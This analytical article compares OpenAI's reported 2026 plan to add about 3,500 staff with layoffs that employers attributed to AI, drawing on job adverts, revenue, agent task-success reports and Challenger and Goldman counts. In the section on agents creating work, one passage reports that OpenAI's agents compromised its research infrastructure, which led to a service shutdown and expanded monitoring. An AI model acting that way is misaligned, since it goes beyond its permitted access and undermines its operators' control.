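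For the same reason, a steady number of adverts does not mean that hiring has stopped. TrueUp counted 728 open jobs in July and FirstIn counted 749 on 21 August, both close to the roughly 700 in March. Revelio counted 1,649 in 2026, more than twice as many, possibly because it counts copies of the same advert on different sites.

TrueUp's largest category was software engineering, with 287 jobs or 39 percent, followed by business operations with 12 percent. Marketing made up 8 percent and sales engineering 7 percent. These shares differ from Epoch AI's but don't necessarily conflict with them, because an engineer who installs OpenAI's software at a bank could count as go-to-market in one breakdown and as engineering in the other. Epoch AI's shares are better for seeing change over time, because the same people sorted both years' adverts.

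Still, OpenAI was advertising 287 engineering vacancies in the summer of 2026, even though writing code is among the things AI does best and the company sells one of the leading tools for it. At the January town hall, Altman had predicted that engineers would spend much less time typing code, but that demand for people who can tell computers what to do would rise as software became cheaper to make. His prediction is a version of the scale effect with highly elastic demand. The adverts are consistent with it, but they don't show how many software engineers OpenAI would have wanted without Codex.

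### Technical ambassadors, Dublin and the services business

The reported "technical ambassadors" belong to the fastest-growing group in Epoch AI's data. The adverts use titles such as AI Success Engineer, Solutions Architect and Forward Deployed Engineer. At an insurer, someone in this kind of role might connect a model to the claims system, test it on old claims, decide which cases a person must still check, and train the staff who will use it.

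Denain and Hutcheson took the growth in these roles as a sign that customers were struggling to make full use of the products. That seems right, and it helps explain why capable AI and a large human workforce can coexist for years. A model may be able to do a task long before a particular company has set up its data, software and rules for the model to do it. Until then, OpenAI needs people to do the setup, and the customer still needs its own staff for the task. The need for ambassadors is therefore some evidence that AI had replaced fewer office workers by early 2026 than its abilities alone would suggest. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the ambassadors' job is to help customers make fuller use of the products.

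OpenAI planned for consulting firms to do some of this work. The Decoder noted that it had formed a "Frontier Alliance" with firms such as McKinsey to bring its agent platform, Frontier, into other companies. By June OpenAI had also launched a services business, soon after Anthropic announced something similar, according to the trade publication CRN. Because of these arrangements, OpenAI's headcount leaves out some of the labor its growth requires. A consultant who spends a year installing Frontier does much the same job as a technical ambassador but is on McKinsey's payroll. The staff of the services business may or may not count toward OpenAI's total, depending on who legally employs them.

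The Dublin office is one of the few parts of the expansion that OpenAI has announced itself. On 27 July 2026 it said it would lease 8,000 square meters there and hire 250 people in engineering and support operations over two years, bringing the staff from just over 100 to 350. The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026) mentioned that Meta and TikTok had cut jobs in Ireland during the previous year, a smaller version of the March contrast. If OpenAI hires at an even pace, about 50 of the 250 will have joined by the end of 2026, less than 2 percent of the 3,500 in the plan.

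In April, OpenAI signed a lease on a London office with room for 544 people, when it had roughly 200 there. A lease costs more than a remark to a journalist, so leases like this one make it more believable that OpenAI intended to grow. They are weak evidence of how fast it would grow, because companies often rent space years before they fill it.

### The contest with Anthropic for business customers

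Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* named Google, whose chatbot was gaining everyday users, as a competitor behind the plan, along with Anthropic. The timing points to Anthropic in particular. Four days before the Financial Times article, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering shifting its focus from consumer projects, such as video generators and devices, to business customers. The growing share of go-to-market vacancies also fits this, although it had already been growing for a year.

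Much of the evidence for Anthropic's lead comes from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense-management software and can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. Two versions of its findings circulated with the hiring story, but they can't both be right, and neither quite matches what Ramp found. According to a published summary of Engadget's article, businesses were "70% more likely" to choose Anthropic than OpenAI. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Issued a ‘Code Red’* reported that first-time buyers chose Anthropic "at three times the rate of OpenAI".

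The first seems to be a misreading of Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, which reported that Anthropic was winning about 70 percent of head-to-head contests with OpenAI among businesses buying AI for the first time. If Anthropic wins 70 contests out of 100 and OpenAI wins 30, buyers are 2.3 times as likely to choose Anthropic, or 133 percent more likely. If they were only 70 percent more likely to choose it, Anthropic would win about 63 contests out of 100.

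The second probably comes from data on spending. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported on 18 March, also from Ramp's data, that Anthropic was taking more than 73 percent of spending by first-time buyers. If the rest went to OpenAI, the ratio is about 2.7 to 1, which someone could round up to three. But a share of spending doesn't measure how often businesses choose Anthropic, because a few large contracts could raise it without any change in the number of customers.

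Both findings also apply only to new buyers. Among all businesses on Ramp, OpenAI was still ahead when the hiring plan became public. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* put the share paying for OpenAI at 35.2 percent in March, compared with 30.6 percent for Anthropic. Anthropic took the lead in April, with 34.4 percent to OpenAI's 32.3 percent. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52 percent of businesses using either supplier used both.

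OpenAI objected to the April figures. A spokesperson told Axios that its large corporate contracts "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card" (*Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). Taken literally, the objection fails, because Ramp counts payments by invoice as well as by card. A stronger objection is that Ramp's data covers only its own customers, and its adoption index counts how many businesses pay a supplier, not how much they pay, so a small design studio has the same weight as a bank with 50,000 users. A company that buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service might not appear as an OpenAI customer either. Ramp's data is good evidence that OpenAI was losing ground among the sort of businesses that use Ramp, but much weaker evidence about the very large companies that technical ambassadors would serve.

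The data also fits poorly with Entrepreneur's account, which presented the hiring plan as Altman's answer to a "code red" he had declared late in 2025 after Anthropic began to dominate the business market. According to Axios, OpenAI was still winning 60 percent of first-time buyers' spending in early December, and the split was even around early January. Tangermann also described the memo differently, writing that Altman had told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Anthropic's large lead among new buyers opened up mostly between January and March, when OpenAI's message on hiring changed from slowing down to nearly doubling.

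### Revenue, and revenue per employee

OpenAI's quarterly revenue grew more than fourfold over the period of the plan. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, reported revenue of about $4.3 billion for the first six months of 2025, an average of about $2.15 billion a quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rise of nearly 50 percent after a period of slower growth.

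At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) also reported that revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below the company's internal projections.

Revenue per employee gives a rough idea of how many people OpenAI needs for a given amount of business. Epoch AI publishes this figure for OpenAI and Anthropic, using company disclosures and media reports, and describes both companies' figures as remarkably high. For comparison, it calculates about $5.1 million per employee for the chipmaker Nvidia, based on Nvidia's annual report.

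New staff counts appear less often than new revenue figures, so Epoch AI assumes that each company's headcount has kept growing at its average rate for the previous six months. This is reasonable for a rough ranking, but the measure can't show whether OpenAI slowed its hiring, because it assumes no slowdown. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a reported headcount may be months old by the time a journalist prints it.

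Even so, OpenAI's sales fairly clearly grew faster than its staff. In the first half of 2025, its revenue was running at $8.6 billion a year, which would be $2.9 million per employee with 3,000 employees and $4.3 million with only 2,000. At $50 billion a year, revenue per employee in November 2026 would be $11.1 million if OpenAI still had 4,500 people, $6.3 million if it had already reached 8,000, and $5 million on Revelio's inflated count from June. The lowest of these 2026 figures is still above the highest for 2025.

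That would fit with AI doing more of the work at OpenAI while growth creates jobs, but the same thing happens at many successful software companies, with or without AI. Serving another million ChatGPT users mainly takes more computing power, and revenue per employee does not include what that power costs. OpenAI spends so heavily on it that losses grew in the same quarter that sales jumped (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The headcount also excludes the work of consulting partners. Separating these explanations would require knowing how much of its employees' work AI had taken over, which revenue does not measure.

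Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic on this measure is even riskier. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. On some of its sales through partners such as Microsoft, OpenAI counts only the part it keeps. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, points out that their headline revenues are therefore not directly comparable. If two companies had the same staff and the same sales to customers, the one using Anthropic's method would appear to need fewer people per dollar of revenue.

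### Changes at the top and pressure on the plan

OpenAI recruited senior people to lead its push into business sales. In December 2025 it hired Denise Dresser, then head of the workplace messaging company Slack, as its first chief revenue officer, according to Fortune's *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI's first revenue chief* (2025). *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists later hires, including the marketing chief of the business software company ServiceNow and the head of Google Cloud's partner programs.

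By late August, Dresser, longtime senior executive Brad Lightcap and Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, were all out, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing reporting by The Verge. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, had taken over day-to-day operations. Simo had been closely involved in how OpenAI should grow. When OpenAI appointed Arvind KC as chief people officer, she said that the way the company scaled "should reflect the future we're helping to create", and the announcement mentioned providing a model for other employers moving to AI-enabled work.

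Several of the executives who would have carried out the March plan left before the end of the year. Their departures don't prove that OpenAI changed its hiring target, but a new team is freer to drop a target that the company never announced. OpenAI was also under financial pressure again. On 6 December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI wanted employees to focus on raising revenue in the short term instead of adding users.

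OpenAI could therefore end 2026 with fewer than 8,000 people for reasons other than AI doing their jobs, such as cutting back because sales missed projections or recruiting too slowly. If its executives then explain the shortfall by saying that AI let them do more with fewer people, as Altman did in January, the claim will need the same scrutiny as any other employer's.

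## Measurements of how much of OpenAI's own work AI does

OpenAI may have wanted thousands more people because its tools could not do the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates what share of the research tasks staff gave the company's AI agents were completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share was 23 percent in March, the month of the hiring report, and 46 percent by October.

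The March figure gives this explanation some support. When the hiring plan became public, agents were finishing fewer than a quarter of these afternoon-long tasks on their own. But the success rate then doubled in seven months, and how much that should have reduced OpenAI's need for people depends on what the company counted as a task and as a success.

### How OpenAI counted tasks and successes

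The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) made clear that the 46 percent is a share of the tasks researchers delegated, not of all research work. Researchers presumably keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail at, so the rate for all two-to-four-hour tasks is probably lower. If researchers delegate harder tasks as the tools improve, the success rate will also rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

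An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how the company graded tasks from January to July:

1. OpenAI took researchers' sessions with coding agents and estimated how long each task would take a person.
2. It grouped the tasks by that estimate, as a rough measure of difficulty.
3. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, for tasks where it could find out how the work had turned out.
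4. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

If the November figures use the same method, the fourth step could substantially change the completion rate. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents completed 46 percent of the other 70, or about 32 tasks. The true rate for all 100 could then be between about 32 percent, if every uncertain task failed, and 62 percent, if every one succeeded. An AI grader may also miss the same mistakes as the agent it is grading.

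Success rates also varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for signs of problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing model-serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, described the second figure as a 75 percent failure rate on complex coding.

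With a spread this wide, the average can rise just because researchers delegate more of the easy tasks. According to the September report, monitoring grew as a share of agents' work between January and August. That shift probably can't account for the whole increase. If 25 percent was the lowest success rate for any kind of two-to-four-hour task in October, no mix of those tasks could have produced March's 23 percent, so the agents must have improved at some of them.

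OpenAI sells these agents, so it has an interest in reporting high numbers, but it also has reasons not to exaggerate. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the time of the September report. Rapid progress makes such regulation more likely. A published failure rate of 75 percent is also unlikely to help OpenAI sell its agents.

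### Spending on agents and the "research intern"

The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to the November report, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen put the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, well below the £2.3 million average cost of an employee at OpenAI's British subsidiary. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but the computing power its researchers use is not available for customers or for training. Spending also doesn't measure output, since failed attempts use computing power too.

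The same caution applies to the most quoted number in the September report. In mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labor for every one of human labor. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The ratio doesn't mean that agents were doing three-quarters of the research, because an agent can spend an hour on something a person would do in five minutes, and several agents can work on parts of the same problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interpreted the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

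OpenAI also announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki had set the goal the previous autumn. The Information reported that he predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI still aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by that date.

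The definition does not specify how often the intern has to succeed. OpenAI set the target, chose the definition and judged the result, and a month later its agents were finishing fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A system can still meet the definition if it completes a three-day task only some of the time, but a manager deciding whether to hire a person cares how reliable the system is.

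### What success on a task implies about a job

When AI does some of the tasks in a job, someone still has to decide which ones to give it, explain them, check the results and redo the failures. The share of tasks that AI completes is therefore a poor estimate of the share of staff time it saves, and an even worse estimate of the share of jobs it eliminates.

Suppose a research team gives agents 100 tasks that would each take three hours by hand, or 300 hours in total. The times in this example are invented, but the success rate below is OpenAI's.

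1. Writing the instructions takes 15 minutes per task, or 25 hours.
2. Checking the results takes 30 minutes per task, or 50 hours.
3. Agents complete 46 tasks. The team does the other 54 by hand, which takes 162 hours.
4. The total is 237 hours, so the team saves 63 hours, or 21 percent.

In this example, AI has automated 46 percent of the tasks but saved only 21 percent of the time. In general, the share of time saved is the success rate minus the overhead, which is the time spent on instructions and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand. The overhead here is 0.75/3, or 25 percent, so agents save time only if they succeed at more than a quarter of their tasks.

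| Success rate | OpenAI figure it matches | Staff hours for 100 tasks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | All two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 306 | −2% |
| 25% | Code for serving models | 300 | 0% |
| 46% | All two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 237 | 21% |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 138 | 54% |

On these assumptions, delegating everything would have wasted a little time in March but saved a fifth of the time by October. So doubling the success rate can matter much more to a manager than it sounds. A team that could save no time with agents when the hiring plan came out might have had good reason to want fewer recruits by autumn.

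The example is also too pessimistic in one way, because it treats every failure as worthless. A researcher can often correct the agent and let it carry on. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If half an hour of help each turned 27 of the 54 failures into successes, the total would fall to 169.5 hours and the saving would rise to 44 percent. The same unaided success rate could therefore mean saving a fifth of the time or more than two-fifths, depending on how many failures researchers can fix.

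These tasks are also only part of a researcher's job. If they take up half of the working week, the 21 percent saving falls to 10.5 percent of the researcher's total time. If a company with 8,000 employees saved this much on every job, it would have needed about 8,900 people to do the same work without AI. OpenAI almost certainly didn't save the same amount everywhere, but substantial automation could still be hard to notice in a plan to add 3,500 people.

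Even if agents did their part of the job perfectly, the rest would take as long as before, which would limit how much they could speed up the work. OpenAI similarly wrote in September that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced, and people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. A company in this position that wants more research has a reason to hire people who are good at planning, setting priorities and judging results.

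OpenAI might be short of computing power, in which case neither more people nor better agents would help much. The number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI noted that its computing capacity had also grown a great deal since 2025, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

Technical support at OpenAI shows how AI can take over a task without eliminating a job. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents became good at this sort of troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time on other improvements to its systems. OpenAI may still hire fewer support engineers in future than it would have without the agents, which would be displacement without a layoff.

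Agents can also create work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Research teams had to rearrange their work, and the company expanded its monitoring. Economists expect automation to create new tasks, and this work is an example because it would not have been needed without the agents. OpenAI did not report how much staff time it took.

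### The future of the firm

In *The future of the firm*, an essay that OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* blog published on 28 October 2026, OpenAI employees Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski considered what might happen to companies as AI agents take on larger pieces of work. They wrote in their own names, not for the company, and said they started managing teams of AI agents at OpenAI at the age of twenty-four.

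The essay describes three ways AI could enter a company. It could work beneath each employee, so that everyone becomes a manager. It could work beside human teams, under the same bosses. Or it could sit between executives and staff, passing information upward and leaving more decisions to the executives. As PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary explains, the essay is an argument based on economic literature, with no new data, and its authors expect parts of all three to happen but none exactly as described.

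The first possibility is closest to OpenAI's hiring in 2026. The essay imagines an accountant called Jace whose agents do the spreadsheets while he does work more like his former boss's. His department doesn't shrink, because the rest of the company is also producing more and needs more accounting. Asirvatham and Mokski argue that if AI can do 90 percent of someone's work, that person could be left with a tenth of a job or could take on a goal ten times as large.

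They attach two conditions to the optimistic version: people must still add something to production, and customers must want ten times the output. The second condition is the scale effect again, and OpenAI is more likely to meet it than an insurer is. The essay accepts that without that demand, fewer people will work or people will work shorter hours. Even the optimistic version removes entry-level jobs, which hurts beginners even if a company never lays anyone off.

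The essay forecasts many more small companies, along with some giant AI holding companies. If that is right, a single company's headcount will become an even poorer guide to employment, since a large employer could shrink while its former staff set up dozens of small firms, or one firm could grow by absorbing work that others used to do. Nothing measured at OpenAI so far tests this forecast.

Asirvatham and Mokski also argue that AI with a broader range is harder to build but easier for a company to adopt. Workers have to learn to use a narrow tool, whereas a manager could directly install a system that does a whole team's work. This would help explain why a high success rate on tasks might have little effect on headcount for some time and then a large one. OpenAI's researchers were still mostly at the first stage in October, with AI succeeding at 46 percent of tasks that take a few hours.

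### The jobs these measurements leave out

OpenAI was automating heavily in 2026 while planning to hire thousands of people, which shows that a company can do both. This makes the weak form of the March argument more convincing, because OpenAI was using its AI extensively and not just selling it. But the measurements come from one part of the company, and they can't show how many people OpenAI would have wanted without its agents.

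Research made up only about 7 percent of OpenAI's advertised roles in early March. The two reports cover somewhat more of the company than this suggests, because the September one counts anyone in the research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. There is much less evidence about the rest of the company. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reported that every department, including Legal and Recruiting, now uses the coding agent Codex as its main AI tool. Up to August 2025, Codex had made up less than 10 percent of the average employee's AI use, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that models process).

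This measures which AI tool people prefer. A lawyer who uses AI for an hour a week and a recruiter who uses it all day would both count if they mostly used Codex. A success rate for monitoring training runs is also almost no help in estimating how much an agent could do in go-to-market roles, the largest group of vacancies in March.

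## Layoff announcements that cite AI

Companies cutting jobs in early 2026 published much less than OpenAI did about how well their AI tools worked. Most gave their reasons in a letter or memo of a page or two. Readers can compare those reasons with each company's earlier hiring and finances, and sometimes with what it did afterwards.

### Block

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, told shareholders on 26 February 2026 that it would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*. He thought a much smaller team using Block's own tools could do more, and he expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year.

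Weak sales can't explain the cut. Gross profit had grown 24 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and Block raised its 2026 forecast in the same letter. Over-hiring is a more plausible rival explanation. The news site Parameter put Block's staff at 3,835 in 2019 and about 13,000 at the 2023 peak. Dorsey wrote that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Block then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025.

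Block was also cutting jobs just before it gave AI as the reason. On 7 February 2026, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that the company was warning hundreds of employees during annual performance reviews that they might lose their jobs. If those reviews would have removed 1,000 people anyway, and the 4,000 cuts announced on 26 February included them, AI could account for at most about 3,000 of the cuts.

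Still, the February 2026 cut was far larger than anything Block had done before. The company had taken a little over two years to go from 13,000 people to just over 10,000, and at that pace it would have needed almost three more years to get below 6,000. AI tools may explain the faster pace, or Dorsey may have decided to finish correcting the over-hiring all at once and offered investors a reason they would like. *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet* notes that Block's stock had lagged for some time. It rose more than 20 percent in early trading after the announcement, Kurtenbach (2026) reported.

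### Snap

Snap, the owner of Snapchat, announced its cuts on 15 April. In *Organizational Changes at Snap*, a memo to employees, chief executive Spiegel (2026) wrote that the changes would affect about 1,000 "team members", including 16 percent of full-time employees. Most headlines treated the two figures as equivalent, but Snap had 5,261 full-time employees at the end of 2025, and 16 percent of that is about 840. The other 160 or so were presumably contractors or part-time staff. Snap also closed more than 300 vacancies.

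Spiegel gave financial reasons first, writing that Snap was pivoting toward profitable growth and would cut its annual costs by more than $500 million. In the next paragraph, he wrote that AI let teams do less repetitive work and move faster. The regulatory filing, as Fortune (2026) quoted it, listed the aims as streamlining operations and reaching "net-income profitability", with no direct mention of AI. The description of these cuts as AI layoffs therefore comes in large part from the press.

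An investor had also asked for almost exactly this cut. The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026) reported that Irenic Capital Management, which held about 2.5 percent of one class of Snap's shares, had published a letter on 31 March recommending that Snap use AI to eliminate roughly 1,000 roles. Irenic could not force Snap to make the cuts, because Spiegel and his co-founder control nearly all the votes. Spiegel also wrote that the review had taken several months. But Snap was under pressure to save money. It had never made a sustained profit, and Irenic estimated that Snap's augmented-reality glasses alone cost $500 million a year, about as much as the whole savings target.

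Snap had already cut 20 percent of its workforce in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and another 10 percent in February 2024.

### Salesforce, Amazon, Atlassian and Oracle

Salesforce, which sells customer management software, made a more specific claim than Block or Snap. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that the company had cut its customer support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling much of the work, so "I need less heads". His claim is easier to check because it covers one department rather than the whole company. It also advertises the company's own products, since Salesforce sells AI agents for customer support.

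When Salesforce cut 133 jobs in San Francisco, Seattle and Bellevue in August 2026, the headline of International Business Times UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) repeated Benioff's year-old remark about support staff. That remark is not evidence about why Salesforce cut these 133 jobs.

In October 2025, Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in a memo that described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. A few days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the cuts were about the company's culture and the layers of management it had built up while growing, and were not really about AI, at least not yet. Anyone who had read only the memo might well have attributed the layoffs to AI. Amazon confirmed another 16,000 corporate cuts in early 2026. The Next Web listed these alongside 1,600 at the workplace software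 company Atlassian and up to 30,000 at Oracle. Atlassian also promoted AI's productivity gains when it made its cuts, in language that The Next Web found strikingly similar to Snap's.

The need to pay for data centers is probably the most important alternative explanation for Oracle's layoffs. Oracle rents computing power to AI companies, including OpenAI, and has borrowed heavily to build more. If it cut staff partly to pay for this, demand for AI contributed to both OpenAI's growth and Oracle's layoffs. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoffs, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, put companies' worldwide AI-related capital spending at more than $1 trillion for 2026.

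### How Challenger counts AI-attributed layoffs

Most totals in the news come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reasons the employers gave. Employers first cited AI in 2023, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025). The firm does not investigate whether the stated reasons are true, as Human Resources Director pointed out in *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

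| Period | Announced cuts citing AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI's share of announced job cuts rose more than fourfold in a year, partly because the total number of announced cuts fell by 41 percent. The 2026 total comes from International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026), and the March figure comes from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026).

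The monthly figures vary too much to track what AI can do. Employers cited AI for about 30 times as many cuts in May as in October, but AI's ability to do office work did not fall by a similar factor over the summer. The count mostly depends on when a few large companies announce layoffs. On 4 December, Lichtenberg used October's figure to describe the count as having "gone flat", although Challenger had published November's rebound the day before.

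A single company can greatly affect a month's AI total, as Procter & Gamble may have done in November. It announced that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The Chinese financial site 中财网 said the company would do this through automation (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Challenger recorded 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. If most of these cuts belong to this plan and Challenger classified them under AI, the plan makes up as much as three-quarters of November's AI total. However, some of those jobs will last until 2030, and "automation" in a supply chain can mean conveyor belts and robots as well as AI models.

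Challenger's count can be too high because it includes plans that companies may later change and relies on the reasons given by employers, who may prefer to blame AI. It also can't divide a cut among several causes by importance. If Challenger put all of Block's cuts under AI, it included any that Block would have made anyway through its performance reviews.

A count of layoffs attributed to AI can also be too low. An employer that stops hiring, or doesn't replace people who leave, has no layoff to announce. Snap's closing of 300 vacancies, for example, reduced the number of jobs available without putting anyone out of work. Most layoffs never make the news. US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month, while Challenger counted about 690,000 announced cuts in eleven months. Other employers leave AI out of their explanation. When Block cut more jobs in November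 2026, its message to staff mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI, Baller Alert reported. A strict count of stated reasons would exclude those cuts, although they sound more like displacement than Snap's do.

### Goldman Sachs's 208,000 and OpenAI's 3,500

Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and the end of October 2026, Lichtenberg reported. Like Challenger, they included only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI. Challenger's total since 2023 was 214,218 by the end of November, according to 中财网. Subtracting November's 20,992 leaves 193,226, about 15,000 fewer than Goldman's figure for nearly the same period, so the two evidently differ in which announcements they include. The totals are fairly close, but that is little assurance of their accuracy because both depend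 on what employers chose to say.

OpenAI planned to add 3,500 jobs in nine months, fewer than Block cut in one day. That increase is 1.7 percent of the 208,000 layoffs in Goldman's total. Those layoffs average about 5,000 a month over 42 months, so OpenAI's whole expansion would match roughly three weeks of them.

The doubts about the count barely affect this comparison. Even if employers had falsely blamed AI for nine out of ten of these cuts, the remaining 20,800 would be almost six times OpenAI's planned increase. But the 3,500 is a net change in one company's headcount, while the 208,000 is a gross count of cuts, without subtracting any hiring by the same employers. Some of the people laid off will also have found other jobs.

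Construction is a closer match in size. Dong and Briggs estimated that employment in construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 higher than in 2022, relative to the industry's general trend. Lichtenberg cautioned that this figure is not a headcount either and that the work ends when the building is finished. The work also does little for a laid-off support agent. But construction is a better place than OpenAI's vacancies to start looking for jobs that the AI boom has created.

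### The charge of AI washing, and the replies to it

Bloomberg reported on suspicions of AI-washing within days of Block's announcement, in an article that Bloomberg Law published as *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026). Crediting AI for layoffs can make a chief executive look far-sighted, whereas admitting to having hired too many people means admitting a mistake. Investors seemed to agree, since Block's shares jumped and Snap's rose about 8 percent on the day of its announcement. But both increases might just as well reflect lower costs. Block expects its February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, which is worth the same to shareholders whatever the reason for the cuts.

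Challenger's data offers some support for the charge. From January through October 2026, employers cited AI for about 73,000 more cuts than in the same months of 2025, while total cuts by technology companies rose by only about 30,000. Most employers citing AI before November seem to have been technology companies, since Andy Challenger said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing it too. If nearly all the earlier AI-attributed cuts were in technology, technology cuts with other stated reasons must have fallen by about 43,000.

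Relabeling would produce this pattern, but so would companies finishing their post-pandemic corrections just as AI began to save them real labor. The gap would also be smaller if other industries had accounted for much of the AI total before November. The pattern is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it can't show how much of the rise is AI washing.

One reply to the charge is that employers also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Telling staff that software has replaced their colleagues hurts morale and can provoke customers and politicians. Burleigh (2026), in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*, wrote that some technology leaders shied away from admitting that their job cuts had to do with AI. Block's November message may be an example. If some employers exaggerate AI's role and others hide it, subtracting the exaggerations alone won't correct the total.

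Altman said in India that some of the layoffs were AI washing and some were real displacement, but he gave no percentage for either in the answer Rogelberg quoted. The Next Web, however, attributed to him the claim that less than 1 percent of job losses in 2025 were due to AI. That doesn't match Challenger's count, in which AI accounted for about 5 percent of announced cuts. The claim could be true of all US layoffs, announced or not, because that total is much larger.

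People who sell AI have business reasons to make very different claims about layoffs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Such a warning is bad publicity in one sense, but it also gives employers an idea of how much they might save. David Stout, who has his own AI company, webAI, to promote, argued in a commentary cited by Rogelberg that technology founders predict mass displacement because they need to justify their spending on AI.

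Dorsey's incentives changed during the year. In February, Block was buying and building AI tools, and its share price was lagging. By November, it was selling the tools it had developed for its own staff through a platform called Builderlab, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). The claim that AI lets a company do without 40 percent of its people is now part of Block's sales pitch, so Dorsey's later statements about how well the cuts went deserve more suspicion than the February letter.

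The sceptics' arguments also need checking. In the Futurism article *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) reported Goldman's total but warned against blaming automation alone, partly because the analytics company ActivTrak had found that people who use AI work 90 minutes longer a day. AI could still save labor overall even if its users work longer. If a company dismisses a third of a team and gives the rest AI tools, those who remain may well work longer days while the team as a whole works fewer hours.

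### A test for a single announcement

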